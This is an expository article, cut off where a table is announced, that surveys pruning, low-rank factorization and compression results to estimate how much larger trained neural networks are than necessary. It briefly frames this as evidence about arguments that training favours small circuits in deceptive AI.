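# How far trained neural networks are from minimal size: evidence from compression

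## What "larger than necessary" means for a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A designer chooses the number of weights, and training then finds their values. For almost any network of practical interest, nobody knows how small another network could be and still perform as well. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists the size a task requires among the field's unknowns and describes the usual workaround, which is to train a network that is too large and then shrink it.

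Some arguments about deceptive AI assume that training favours small or fast circuits, where a circuit is the computation a network carries out, described as simple operations wired together. If trained networks are much larger than they need to be, that may count against the assumption, depending on what "larger" means.

First, how training works. A loss function turns the network's error on an example into a single number, and training tries to lower the average of that number over many examples. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if the weight moved slightly, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

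w ← w − η · (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Here η is the step size, and training repeats the step many times on different examples. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay makes many weights small but rarely exactly zero, because the shrinkage is proportional to each weight's size.

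### Four ways to count size

At least four measures of size are in common use:

- Nonzero weights: the number of weights that differ from zero. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, lowers this number.
- Total parameters: every weight the architecture has a place for, zero or not.
- Bits: the storage the network takes up, which depends on how precisely each weight is stored as well as on how many there are.
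- Operations per input: the multiplications and additions needed to process one input (for a language model, one token, which is a word or a piece of one).

Parameter count and computation can rank the same networks in opposite orders. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared variants of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of weights at every layer, so it has few parameters but does as much computation as a network with separate weights for each layer. The Switch Transformer is a "mixture of experts", which holds many alternative blocks of weights but sends each token through only a few of them, so it has many parameters but does little computation per token. The Universal Transformer looked better than the Switch Transformer on quality per parameter and worse on quality per operation.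 The two techniques can also be combined. *Tying the Loop* (2026) treats sharing experts between layers as a way to reduce the number of distinct parameters without changing the computation per token.

The gap between measures of size is large in current models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has 552 billion in its main body and uses 8 billion per token while processing a prompt and 16 billion while generating an answer. The new Flash model has nearly twice as many total parameters as the old one, but its active parameters (those used per token, a rough proxy for operations) are fewer when it processes a prompt and more numerous when it generates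 an answer.

Bits need a calculation, because people often assume that removing 90% of the weights makes a network ten times smaller. Take a network with 16-bit weights and prune it to 90% sparsity, meaning that 90% of its weights are zero. The surviving values are useless without a record of where they belong. If the survivors are scattered without any pattern, the shortest possible record takes, per position,

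0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

The surviving values themselves take 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 bits per position. Together that is 2.07 bits where the full network needed 16, a 7.7-fold reduction. *Interspace Pruning* (2022) does the same accounting for pruned image-recognition networks, and *BitSparse* (2026) derives a near-identical formula for the intermediate values a network computes. The positions cost something because the choice of which weights survive is part of the solution. Only a pattern fixed in advance is free, as Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, point out. (Removing whole units is nearly free too, since what remains is an ordinary smaller network.)

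Practical formats do worse than the ideal. Applying the storage formulas that Macko and Boža give for two simple formats to 16-bit weights yields the following reductions:

| Sparsity | Nonzero weights | Storage, ideal record | Storage, one bit per position | Storage, 16-bit index per surviving weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold | none |
| 90% | 10-fold | 7.7-fold | 6.2-fold | 5-fold |
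| 95% | 20-fold | 14.7-fold | 8.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 66-fold | 13.8-fold | 50-fold |

The record of the nonzero weights' positions takes up a larger share of storage when each weight is stored in fewer bits. With 4-bit weights, 90% sparsity reduces storage only about 4.6-fold, and the positions take up more than half of what remains.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, pruned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with about 7 billion weights, to 95% sparsity and ran it with Macko and Boža's software. Memory use fell from 13.6 to 2.19 gigabytes, and the model wrote text 3.2 times faster. The pruned network is therefore twenty times smaller by number of nonzero weights but 6.2 times smaller by memory use. For the arguments about deception, nonzero weights seem closest to what "small circuit" means and operations per input closest to "fast circuit",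 and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Minimal size and the slack ratio

Fix a task, a size measure and a loss tolerance ε, which is the increase in loss that still counts as equal performance. If the trained network has loss L, then

minimal size = size of the smallest network with loss at most L + ε

slack ratio = size of the trained network ÷ minimal size

A slack ratio of 1 means no smaller network would suffice. A ratio of 20 means a network one-twentieth the size would suffice, whether or not anyone has found it.

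How far a network can be compressed depends heavily on how much increase in loss is tolerated. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) build this tolerance into their definition of compressibility. They compress a model until its loss has risen by a stated ε, then record how much they compressed it. For their main results they chose ε = 0.5, near the point where the loss began to climb steeply. This is fairly generous, because a rise of 0.5 in loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.

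Jang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B show how the choice of tolerance affects the slack ratio that can be established. The full model has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose to 7.52 at 70% sparsity, 11.60 at 90% and 13.48 at 95%, which correspond to loss increases of about 0.32, 0.75 and 0.90. Counted in nonzero weights, the slack ratio is therefore at least 3.3 for a tolerance of 0.5 and at least 20 for a tolerance of 1.0. These results don't establish any slack for a tolerance of 0.1.

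A smaller network that performs within the tolerance sets an upper bound on the minimal size, and so a lower bound on the slack ratio. The bound holds whether the smaller network was produced by pruning, training from scratch or writing the weights by hand. For example, DeepSeek found the base version of V4.1-Flash comparable to the base version of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters, or nearly half if a separate lookup memory of 196 billion parameters is included. DeepSeek attributes the result partly to better training data. That is relevant to why V4-Pro is as large as it is, but the result still shows that V4-Pro's level of performance on those tests does not require a network of its size.

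A failed compression shows only that one procedure, starting from one set of weights, did not find a smaller network that works. For example, SparseGPT, a popular method that prunes a finished model in one go without retraining, gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 1,514 at 90% sparsity and 5,619 at 95%, far too high for the model to be useful. Results like these encouraged the view that language models cannot be pruned much beyond 50 to 70% sparsity. Jang and colleagues then pruned the same model gradually, training the remaining weights as they went, and got perplexities of 11.60 at 90% and 13.48 at 95%. Even retraining after SparseGPT's pruning brought the perplexity at 95% down to 18.75. These results show that the earlier limit came from the pruning method. Showing that no smaller network would work requires an argument that covers every smaller network, and pruning experiments cannot supply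 one, however many of them fail.

### Exact redundancy, and why true minima are rarely known

In one simple setting the minimal number of units is easy to compute, at least for a tolerance of zero. Take a network with one input x and a single hidden layer of h units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight b, adds a constant c, and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The network multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight a, sums them, and adds a final constant d:

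f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

That makes 3h + 1 weights, counting the constants. Suppose two units have the same incoming weights and constants, and contribute 2 tanh(3x + 1) and 5 tanh(3x + 1) to the output. Their sum is 7 tanh(3x + 1), so one unit with outgoing weight 7 can replace both without changing the function.

A unit is also redundant in three other cases. If its outgoing weight is zero, it contributes nothing. If its incoming weight is zero, it contributes only a constant, which d can absorb. And if its incoming weight and constant are exactly the negatives of another unit's, the two can be merged by flipping the sign of its outgoing weight, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). So if the example also contains 4 tanh(−3x − 1) and 6 tanh(0.5), the four units add up to 3 tanh(3x + 1) plus a constant of about 2.77, which reduces the thirteen weights to four.

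Sussmann proved in 1992 that this list is complete, meaning that if none of the four cases applies, no network of this form with fewer units computes the same function. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) uses this result to give a fast algorithm for finding the minimum number of units. The algorithm sorts the units by incoming weight and constant, merges those that match, drops any that cancel, and counts the units that remain.

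Trained networks are unlikely to contain exact matches. If the weights were random, two units would match exactly with probability zero, and a companion paper, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023), calls exactly redundant networks a vanishing minority. Training does not pick weights at random, and the same paper conjectures that it may favor redundant settings. Near matches, such as 3x + 1 and 3.01x + 0.99, are more plausible. So the useful question is whether changing each weight by at most a small amount r can produce a network that compresses exactly to a given number of units.

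That question is NP-complete, so no fast method can answer it in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The proof represents each unit as a point in the plane, with its incoming weight and constant as coordinates. A group of units can merge, after small changes, if a single square of side 2r covers all their points. Finding the fewest units then means finding the fewest squares that cover every point, and one can arrange the points so that a small enough cover exists exactly when a given logical formula has a solution.

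Farrugia-Roberts warns against overstating this result. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the proof uses networks specially constructed to be difficult. Clustering data points is equally hard in theory, but people routinely do it successfully in practice. The same paper gives a fast approximate method that always returns a valid upper bound on the number of units needed.

Three other obstacles seem more serious in practice. A smaller network needs to match the large one only on inputs that actually occur, which permits many solutions that merging would never find. Networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function, so the smallest adequate network may have very different weights from the trained one. Networks with many layers also have further kinds of redundancy, which no one had catalogued when Farrugia-Roberts wrote. Trying every option is impractical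 too, because even a toy network with 100 weights has about 17 trillion ways to keep ten of them, and each would need retraining to be judged fairly.

### Allotted size and effective size

In the example above the designer provided four units and the solution used one. Allotted size is the number of parameters the designer provided. Effective size is how much of that capacity the solution uses. For a real network effective size has no agreed exact definition, but the distinction is still needed. Hoefler and colleagues mention a case in which 5% of a network's parameters sufficed to predict the other 95%. And as Urdshals and colleagues note, two networks can reach the same loss in very different ways, one by memorizing its training examples with a large share of its weights and the other by means of a general rule that needs few. The two could have identical architectures, and the parameter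 count would not tell them apart. (Their own preferred gauge, the local learning coefficient, can be at most half the parameter count and may be far lower.)

Gradient descent on a fixed architecture changes the values of the weights but not their number. A billion-weight network trained to add two single digits will still have a billion weights at the end, however simple the method it has learned. The designer chooses the parameter count, so a large count alone is not evidence about which solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

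Weight decay pushes idle weights towards zero, but it does not always reduce a network to its minimal size, because it penalises the sum of squared weights rather than the number of weights. In the earlier example, 7 tanh(3x + 1), a single unit has a penalty of 7² + 3² + 1² = 59. Splitting it into two identical units with outgoing weights of 3.5 lowers the penalty to 2 × (3.5² + 3² + 1²) = 44.5, so weight decay favours the redundant version. If the original outgoing weight is 2 instead of 7, the single unit has the lower penalty, 14 against 22.

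It helps to split the slack ratio into two factors:

slack ratio = (allotted size ÷ effective size) × (effective size ÷ minimal size)

The ratio of allotted to effective size measures how much more capacity the designer provided than the trained network uses. The ratio of effective to minimal size compares the solution gradient descent found with the smallest that would have worked. Most compression experiments bound the product of these ratios without separating them. Methods that barely change the weights, such as merging near-duplicate units, mainly reveal unused capacity in the existing solution. When a method retrains heavily or starts from scratch, the resulting small network may compute its answers differently from the original. Its size is then an upper bound on the minimal size but a poor guide to how much of its capacity the original used.

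## Pruning finished networks

Pruning starts from a network that someone has already trained and deletes weights from it. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Score every weight by how much its removal would raise the loss.
2. Set the weights with the lowest scores to zero and hold them there.
3. Train the surviving weights for a while, so that they can compensate.
4. Repeat until the network reaches the intended sparsity.

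The upper bounds that pruning gives on the minimal size of language models have fallen a lot since 2025, though by less than the headline sparsity figures suggest.

### Scoring the weights

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, on the theory that a small weight does little. This fails when the loss is very sensitive to a small weight. A better score comes from a Taylor expansion, which estimates how the loss changes when the weights change slightly:

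ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ Δwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Δwᵢ Δwⱼ

Here Δwᵢ is the change in weight i, gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and Hᵢⱼ is the curvature, meaning how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Training has already brought the slopes close to zero, so the first sum drops out. Computing the curvature for every pair of weights is hopeless in a large network (7 billion weights form about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs), so the score keeps only the terms where i and j are the same weight. Removing weight i means changing it by −wᵢ, which leaves

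sᵢ = ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

or half the curvature times the squared weight. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 scores 1.0, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.5 scores 0.25. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 first, even though deleting it costs four times as much.

Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published this score in 1989 in *Optimal Brain Damage*. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues returned to scoring weights by magnitude alone, but alternated pruning with retraining, and reported roughly tenfold reductions for image classifiers without loss of accuracy. The second-order score now takes little compute even for large models. Adam, the standard training algorithm, keeps a running average of each weight's squared slope, which roughly tracks the curvature once the model has converged. Jang and colleagues used this average in place of Hᵢᵢ and found no consistent gain from a more careful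 estimate.

Ignoring pairs can make the scores misleading, as a network with two weights shows. Let the loss be (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², with both weights at 1, so that the loss is zero. Each weight has a score of 1, and deleting either one raises the loss by 1. Deleting both raises it by 4, twice the sum of their scores. But if we delete one and then train the other, the remaining weight moves to 2 and the loss returns to zero. So the scores can understate the damage from removing many weights at once, and overstate the damage when training follows. Both errors are reasons to remove weights a few at a time and train in between.

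### One-shot and gradual pruning

One-shot pruning removes everything in a single step, with or without training afterwards. Gradual pruning follows a schedule, most often this one:

S(t) = S_final × [1 − (1 − t/T)³]

where S(t) is the sparsity after t of the T pruning steps. For a target of 90%, sparsity reaches 52% a quarter of the way through, 79% at the halfway point and 89% at three quarters. The early cuts are large because there is plenty to spare, and the late ones are small.

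The pruning schedule matters more when more weights are removed. Jang and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B both gradually and in one shot, with the same pruning score and the same amount of training. At 70% sparsity the perplexities differed by 0.01. At 90% the perplexity was 11.60 with gradual pruning and 14.11 with one-shot pruning, and at 99% the gap was 8.68. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026). Pruning in a single step was slightly better at 50% (6.54 against 6.66) and much worse at 90% (34.17 against 20.98). Splitting the pruning into four steps reduced the 90% figure from 34.17 to 22.04, so using more steps than that seems to add little.

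The choice of score matters less. On OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, Jang and colleagues got a perplexity of 43.84 at 90% sparsity with the second-order score and 47.62 with magnitude, a difference in loss of less than 0.1. The perplexity with magnitude rose to 54.79 when they ranked all the network's weights together instead of layer by layer, because some parts of the network have smaller weights than others and a common threshold removed nearly all the weights in those parts.

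### The wall at 50 to 60%

When language models grew to billions of weights, retraining them after pruning seemed to require too much computation, and most researchers turned to one-shot methods, which skip that step. The two best known, SparseGPT and Wanda, prune the network one layer at a time. They run a small sample of text through the model, typically 128 passages or about 260,000 tokens, and choose which weights to delete so as to change the layer's output as little as possible. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate, while Wanda leaves them unchanged.

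These methods work well at moderate sparsity but fail at higher levels. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for SparseGPT on Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity on WikiText-2 (the Wikipedia text used in the previous section) is 5.47 before pruning. Perplexity was 7.01 at 50% sparsity, 10.20 at 60%, 27.12 at 70% and 107 at 80%. Other one-shot methods failed at similar sparsities, and researchers began to speak of a sparsity wall. This was odd because 90% sparsity had been common for earlier networks.

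Lee and colleagues blame the layer-by-layer approach. Small errors in each layer compound as they pass through the next. Early layers stay fixed while later ones change, so the layers can't adjust to each other. Matching the original's internal outputs is also a stand-in for the real goal of predicting text, and a good sparse network might have quite different internal values. In one of their experiments, matching outputs worked better than training on text prediction when data was scarce, but it soon stopped improving as they added data, while training on text prediction kept improving.

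Their own method, ELSA, trains the whole network at once and keeps two copies of the weights. The first copy trains on text in the ordinary way. The second is the closest sparse version of the first, with closeness weighted by curvature. A penalty pulls the first copy towards the second, and a running sum of the differences between them strengthens the pull wherever a gap persists, until the two roughly coincide. The process used 67 million tokens of web text and took under two hours on four GPUs.

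Two methods from autumn 2026 went further. BEST, from Jang and colleagues, prunes gradually, using the second-order score and a carefully chosen learning rate. It updates the set of deleted weights 50 times in the first half of training, then trains the remaining weights in the second half. ETAPS, from Randrianantenaina and colleagues, freezes the original weights and trains corrections to a small subset of them over 32 pruning stages. It scores each weight by its magnitude times the average size of its slope. Because it trains so few corrections, it can prune Llama-2-7B on one GPU in about 1.7 hours.

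The table gives perplexities for Llama-2-7B on WikiText-2, with the number of training tokens each method used.

| Sparsity | ELSA, 67 million | ETAPS, 67 million | BEST, 67 million | BEST, 524 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.50 | 6.66 | – | – |
| 70% | 13.20 | 10.99 | 12.58 | 7.52 |
| 80% | 20.83 | 14.17 | – | – |
| 90% | 26.97 | 20.98 | 18.84 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 38.91 | 28.56 | 24.34 | 13.48 |
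| 99% | 55.94 | 46.13 | 41.05 | 19.67 |

Much of the improvement comes from training, and relatively little from the design of the method. At 70% sparsity, going from ELSA to BEST on the same data lowers the loss by 0.05, and giving BEST more and different data lowers it by another 0.51. At 90% the two contributions are 0.36 and 0.49. (The longer run also switched from web text to a more varied collection, so these numbers don't separate the amount of data from its quality.)

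Retraining greatly improves even the simplest of the older methods. Jang and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B to 90% sparsity in one shot by weight magnitude, then trained the remaining weights on the same 524 million tokens. Perplexity was 13.18, compared with 11.60 for BEST. So the older methods seem to have failed at high sparsity mostly because the networks weren't retrained. Lee and colleagues' criticism of the layer-by-layer approach may still be right, but it explains a smaller part of the gap.

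### How equal is the performance?

Perplexity makes these losses look milder than they are because it starts low and rises by seemingly modest amounts. For Llama-2-7B, the table below lists perplexity alongside the increase in loss in nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The last column shows the average score on seven multiple-choice tests of reading and common sense, where guessing would score about 36%.

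| Sparsity | Perplexity (BEST) | Increase in loss | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 0 | 59.7% |
| 70% | 7.52 | 0.32 | 52.1% |
| 90% | 11.60 | 0.75 | 42.3% |
| 95% | 13.48 | 0.90 | 39.7% |
| 99% | 19.67 | 1.28 | 37.8% |

For comparison, Llama-2-13B, the next model up in the same family, has a perplexity of 4.88, so nearly doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 0.11. Pruning the 7B model to 70% raises the loss by almost three times that amount.

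At 99% sparsity the network still predicts text far better than chance, giving the correct next token a typical probability of 5%, compared with 18% for the full model. But on the multiple-choice tests it scores within two points of guessing. Avoiding total collapse at this sparsity was a real advance over earlier methods, but the pruned network does not match the full model's performance.

Pruning harms performance on tasks with several steps much sooner. When Jang and colleagues pruned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 70% sparsity, its loss on WikiText-2 rose by only 0.26, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 88% to 28%. A tolerance that looks strict on average text can therefore allow a large drop in ability. Training the pruned model on similar problems, which Jang and colleagues did not do, might restore some of the lost accuracy.

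With that caution, the results at 50% and 99% sparsity extend the earlier lower bounds on the slack ratio of Llama-2-7B, counted in nonzero weights:

| Loss tolerance | Highest sparsity within it | Slack ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (strict) | no result | at least 1 |
| 0.2 | 50% | at least 2 |
| 0.5 (moderate) | 70% | at least 3.3 |
| 1.0 (loose) | 95% | at least 20 |
| 1.3 | 99% | at least 100 |

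The 50% entry uses the single-step version of ETAPS, which degrades performance by 0.18. The jump between 0.5 and 1.0 is partly due to which sparsity levels people happened to test. Results at 80% sparsity with BEST's longer training would probably smooth it out.

The larger ratios are also overstated, because they count only the weights that a method is allowed to prune. Pruning methods usually skip the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, which in Llama-2-7B hold about 260 million weights, or 4% of the total. With these tables left unpruned, 95% sparsity shrinks the network about 11-fold rather than 20-fold, and 99% sparsity shrinks it about 21-fold rather than 100-fold. At 70% sparsity the correction is small.

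For Qwen2.5-32B, a larger Alibaba model, BEST increased loss by 0.27 at 70% and 0.68 at 90%, slightly better than for Llama-2-7B. For OPT-125M, the increases were only 0.11 and 0.46, which would put its slack ratio at about 10 for a moderate tolerance. But OPT-125M is an older and much weaker model, and the extra training may itself have improved it, which would hide some of the damage from pruning.

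### Comparing with a dense network of the same size

Small networks trained in the ordinary way are only somewhat worse than large ones, so a slack ratio of 20 at a loose tolerance is less impressive than it sounds. If a dense network (one with no weights removed) with 350 million weights came within 0.9 of Llama-2-7B, we would have learned nothing from pruning that we couldn't learn by training the small network. The more informative test is whether a sparse network beats a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights.

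For networks that are sparse throughout training, the answer is yes. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, trained Llama-style models in which only the largest weights took part in each step, and fitted the loss with

L = a / (N × eff)ᵇ + c / Dᵈ + e

where N is the number of weight positions, zero or not, D is the amount of training data, and a, b, c, d and e are constants. The factor eff says what fraction of the positions count as effective parameters. It was 0.871 at 50% sparsity and 0.622 at 75%. So a network with a billion positions, three quarters of them zero, performs like a dense network of 622 million weights while having only 250 million nonzero ones. That is a gain of 2.49 per nonzero weight, and the figure for 50% sparsity is 1.74.

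The comparison is at equal loss, so this gives a slack ratio of about 2.5 even at a strict tolerance, where pruning Llama-2-7B gave no gain. Counted in bits, the ratio drops to about 2.1, because by the formula in the previous section the 75%-sparse network needs about 4.8 bits per position at 16-bit precision and the matching dense network needs the equivalent of 10. The evidence is also fairly thin, since *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) notes that the sparsity part of the law rests on limited experiments.

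In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure with a different method, pruning dense models gradually during their initial training. They tried 80 schedules. The best one left the model dense for the first quarter of the computation, pruned it through the middle half, and trained the remaining weights for the last quarter. Most of their models had between 58 and 468 million weights, and each was trained on at least ten times as much text as the usual rule for efficient training recommends. Final loss depended on the average number of weights over the course of training rather than the number left at the end. At 80% final sparsity, the average was about 40% of the starting size, so the finished network matched the loss of a dense network twice as large.

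This result may mean that many weights help a network learn but are not needed after training. If so, trained networks would normally have some unneeded weights, whatever kind of solution the training finds.

*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studied sparse models trained for many passes over a limited amount of text. At a fixed number of nonzero weights, moderate sparsity helped most, and very high sparsity limited the model's performance.

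The evidence from networks pruned after training is more mixed. Jang and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B to 90.5% sparsity, which by their count leaves as many weights as OPT-125M has. The pruned model had a perplexity of 25.23 and the small dense model 27.60 (lower is better). In a second comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B at 67% sparsity had a perplexity of 12.03 and the dense Qwen2.5-0.5B had 12.87. These are differences in loss of 0.09 and 0.07, which Jang and colleagues call narrow. The pruned models also had extra training, while the small dense models were used as their developers released them.

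With less retraining, a pruned network can perform worse than a dense one with the same number of weights. The best method that Lee and colleagues tested on Llama-2-13B gave a perplexity of 5.73 (lower is better) at 50% sparsity, with about 6.5 billion nonzero weights. The dense Llama-2-7B has about the same number of weights and a perplexity of 5.47.

So a heavily pruned finished network is at best slightly better than an ordinary network with the same number of weights. Most of the very large ratios in the previous table reflect how slowly loss rises as networks of any kind get smaller. They are valid bounds, but they provide little evidence about waste in Llama-2-7B in particular.

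### Removing whole units and layers

Pruning can also remove larger pieces of a network, such as hidden units, attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens) or entire layers. This leaves an ordinary smaller network that runs faster on standard hardware. Reducing the number of nonzero weights this way also reduces the number of parameters, bits and operations.

Removing whole units, attention heads or layers harms performance much more than removing individual weights. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) removed half of Llama-3.1-8B by taking out units and attention heads, then adjusted the remaining weights by least squares, without gradient training. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.4 to 39.3, an increase in loss of 1.8. The 2025 method 2SSP did slightly better on this model, with a perplexity of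 34.8. Removing whole layers did more damage. ShortGPT, which deletes the layers that change their input least, had a perplexity above 14,000 in the same comparison. Removing half the individual weights of Llama-2-7B in one shot raises its loss by only about 0.2.

Larger models tolerated this pruning better. At 50% sparsity, the perplexity of Qwen3-32B rose from 7.6 to 15.2, a loss increase of 0.69, compared with 1.64 for Qwen3-0.6B. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues describe 95% sparsity as achievable with this method, but the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B at that level was 1,696, far outside any tolerance considered here.

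Retraining also helps a great deal here. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) pruned the language part of three models that answer questions about images, each with between 3 and 7 billion weights. By retraining on only 5% of the original data, they could keep over 95% of the original performance. Their recommendations cover reductions of up to about 45%. Recovery worked best when the pruned network also learned to imitate the internal values of the original, a form of distillation. Removing layers hurt complex reasoning more than thinning every layer did. This may be because a chain of reasoning needs a certain number of sequential steps and each layer supplies one, but the study did not test this.

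It matters a lot which weights are removed. A network that can lose half of its individual weights with little drop in performance usually cannot lose half of its units, because the idle capacity is spread throughout the weight matrices rather than concentrated in separate parts that could be removed.

### Whether the original contained the smaller network

All the very sparse networks above have gone through retraining, so the earlier caution applies: they may compute their answers differently from the original. BEST can change every surviving weight, over 4,000 training steps. Its success shows that gradient descent can reach a small solution from the finished network, but the original need not have been using that solution already. (Restarting the survivors from their values before training is a different experiment, which belongs to the research on winning tickets.)

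The clearest evidence about the original network comes from methods that leave the remaining weights unchanged. In Lee and colleagues' tests, one such method, Wanda, deleted half the weights of Llama-2-7B. This raised the loss by 0.24, to a perplexity of 6.92, so the original contains, unaltered, a network half its size that performs nearly as well. Deleting 60% of the weights raised the loss by 0.68, and the method fails beyond that. The 50% result suggests that, in the slack ratio, allotted size is at least about twice effective size at a tolerance of 0.24.

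Randrianantenaina and colleagues' results fall in between, because ETAPS limits how many weights it may correct. The default limit is the number of weights that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, would add at rank 32, which is roughly 80 million for Llama-2-7B. At 90% sparsity about 650 million weights survive, so at least seven in eight of them keep exactly their original values. Perplexity was 20.98 with the default limit, 20.70 with a quarter of that limit (which leaves about 97% of the surviving weights unchanged), and 463 with no corrections.

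BEST, which could change every surviving weight, scored 18.84 with the same 67 million tokens, only 0.11 nats better than ETAPS. At that budget, most of the benefit of retraining at 90% sparsity therefore seems to come from adjusting a small minority of weights. This makes it more plausible that the sparse network is a repaired piece of the original rather than a new solution, but the repaired piece is still 1.3 nats worse than the full model. BEST's much better score of 11.60 took nearly eight times as much training, again with every surviving weight free to change, and nobody has shown how much of the original network's way of computing remains in the result.

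## Low-rank factorization and fewer bits per weight

Pruning helps only where individual weights can be set to zero, but a weight matrix can have no zeros and still be simple. For example, a 4096 × 4096 matrix in which every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column can have 16.8 million nonzero entries, all determined by just 8,192 numbers. Low-rank factorization exploits this kind of redundancy. Quantization keeps every weight but stores each one less precisely.

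### The singular value decomposition

The matrix just described has rank one. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the layer's input and each u a direction in its output. All of them have length one, and the v's are at right angles to each other, as are the u's. The singular value σ is the strength with which the layer turns input along v into output along u, and the terms run from the largest σ to the smallest. Here is a small example, with semicolons between rows:

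[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The singular values are 4 and 2. Truncation keeps the first r terms and drops the rest. Keeping one term here leaves [2 2; 2 2], which is off by 1 in each of its four entries. The squared errors add to 4, the square of the dropped singular value. In general, the total squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, and by the Eckart–Young theorem no other matrix of rank r comes closer.

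A rank-r matrix with m rows and n columns can be stored as two thin matrices with r(m + n) entries between them. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, that is 8192r entries, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Factorization saves space only when r is below 2048. Halving the number of entries takes r = 1024, which requires dropping three quarters of the 4096 rank-one terms. The number of operations falls in the same proportion, because the layer can multiply its input by one thin matrix and then by the other.

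*Pivoting Factorization* (Zhao, Zhang and Cannistraci, 2025) points out that two thin matrices still hold more numbers than they need to. In a rank-r matrix, some set of r rows is enough to build all the others, so one can store those r rows in full and only r coefficients for each remaining row. For an m × n matrix, this takes r(m + n) − r² numbers instead of r(m + n). For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at r = 2048, that is 12.6 million instead of 16.8 million, and the rank at which storage is half that of the full matrix rises from 1024 to about 1200. The layer computes exactly the same function as it does with the two thin matrices, so this additional saving does not reduce performance.

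### Factoring for the inputs that occur

Truncating the weight matrices directly fails badly. Zhao and colleagues report that truncating Llama-2-7B to 90% of its parameters raises its perplexity from 5.47 to 16,063.

Plain truncation treats all input directions as equally important, but a layer's actual inputs are much larger in some directions than in others. Suppose that in the example above, typical inputs are ten times larger along v₂ than along v₁. The first term then contributes 4 × 1 to the output and the second contributes 2 × 10. Plain truncation drops the second term and loses most of the output.

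Input-aware methods minimize the error in the layer's output instead, ‖WX − W′X‖², where W′ is the low-rank replacement and the columns of X are inputs recorded while the model reads a sample of text. The exact solution takes four steps:

1. Record X, and find a matrix L such that LLᵀ = XXᵀ.
2. Multiply W by L, which stretches each input direction according to how much it is used.
3. Truncate the SVD of the product.
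4. Undo the stretching by multiplying by the inverse of L.

Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, compared the two objectives on LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68 before compression. When they kept 80% of the parameters, perplexity rose to about 20,000 if they factored the weights alone and to 7.89 if they accounted for the inputs. The curvature term in the previous section's pruning scores plays a similar role, since a weight matters more when its input is large.

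A compressed model can match the original weights more closely and still perform worse. In *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression*, Khilar (2026) factored neighbouring layers jointly, for one type of attention matrix in the open research model Pythia 1.4B. The method's error in reproducing the weights was 37% lower than that of SVD-LLM, a widely used input-aware method. But its error on the layers' real inputs was three times as large, and the compressed model's perplexity was 159, compared with 50 for SVD-LLM.

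Sinha and Fleuret improved the results further by training the factors within each block of layers to reproduce the original block's output. At 80% this lowered perplexity from 7.89 to 6.89. It also lowered the perplexity of the weights-only version from about 20,000 to 7.35, using only a few hundred samples of text.

### How far factorization goes

Zhao and colleagues combined their compact storage with an input-aware fit in MPIFA, a method that uses no gradient training. The table gives perplexities for Llama-2-7B on WikiText-2.

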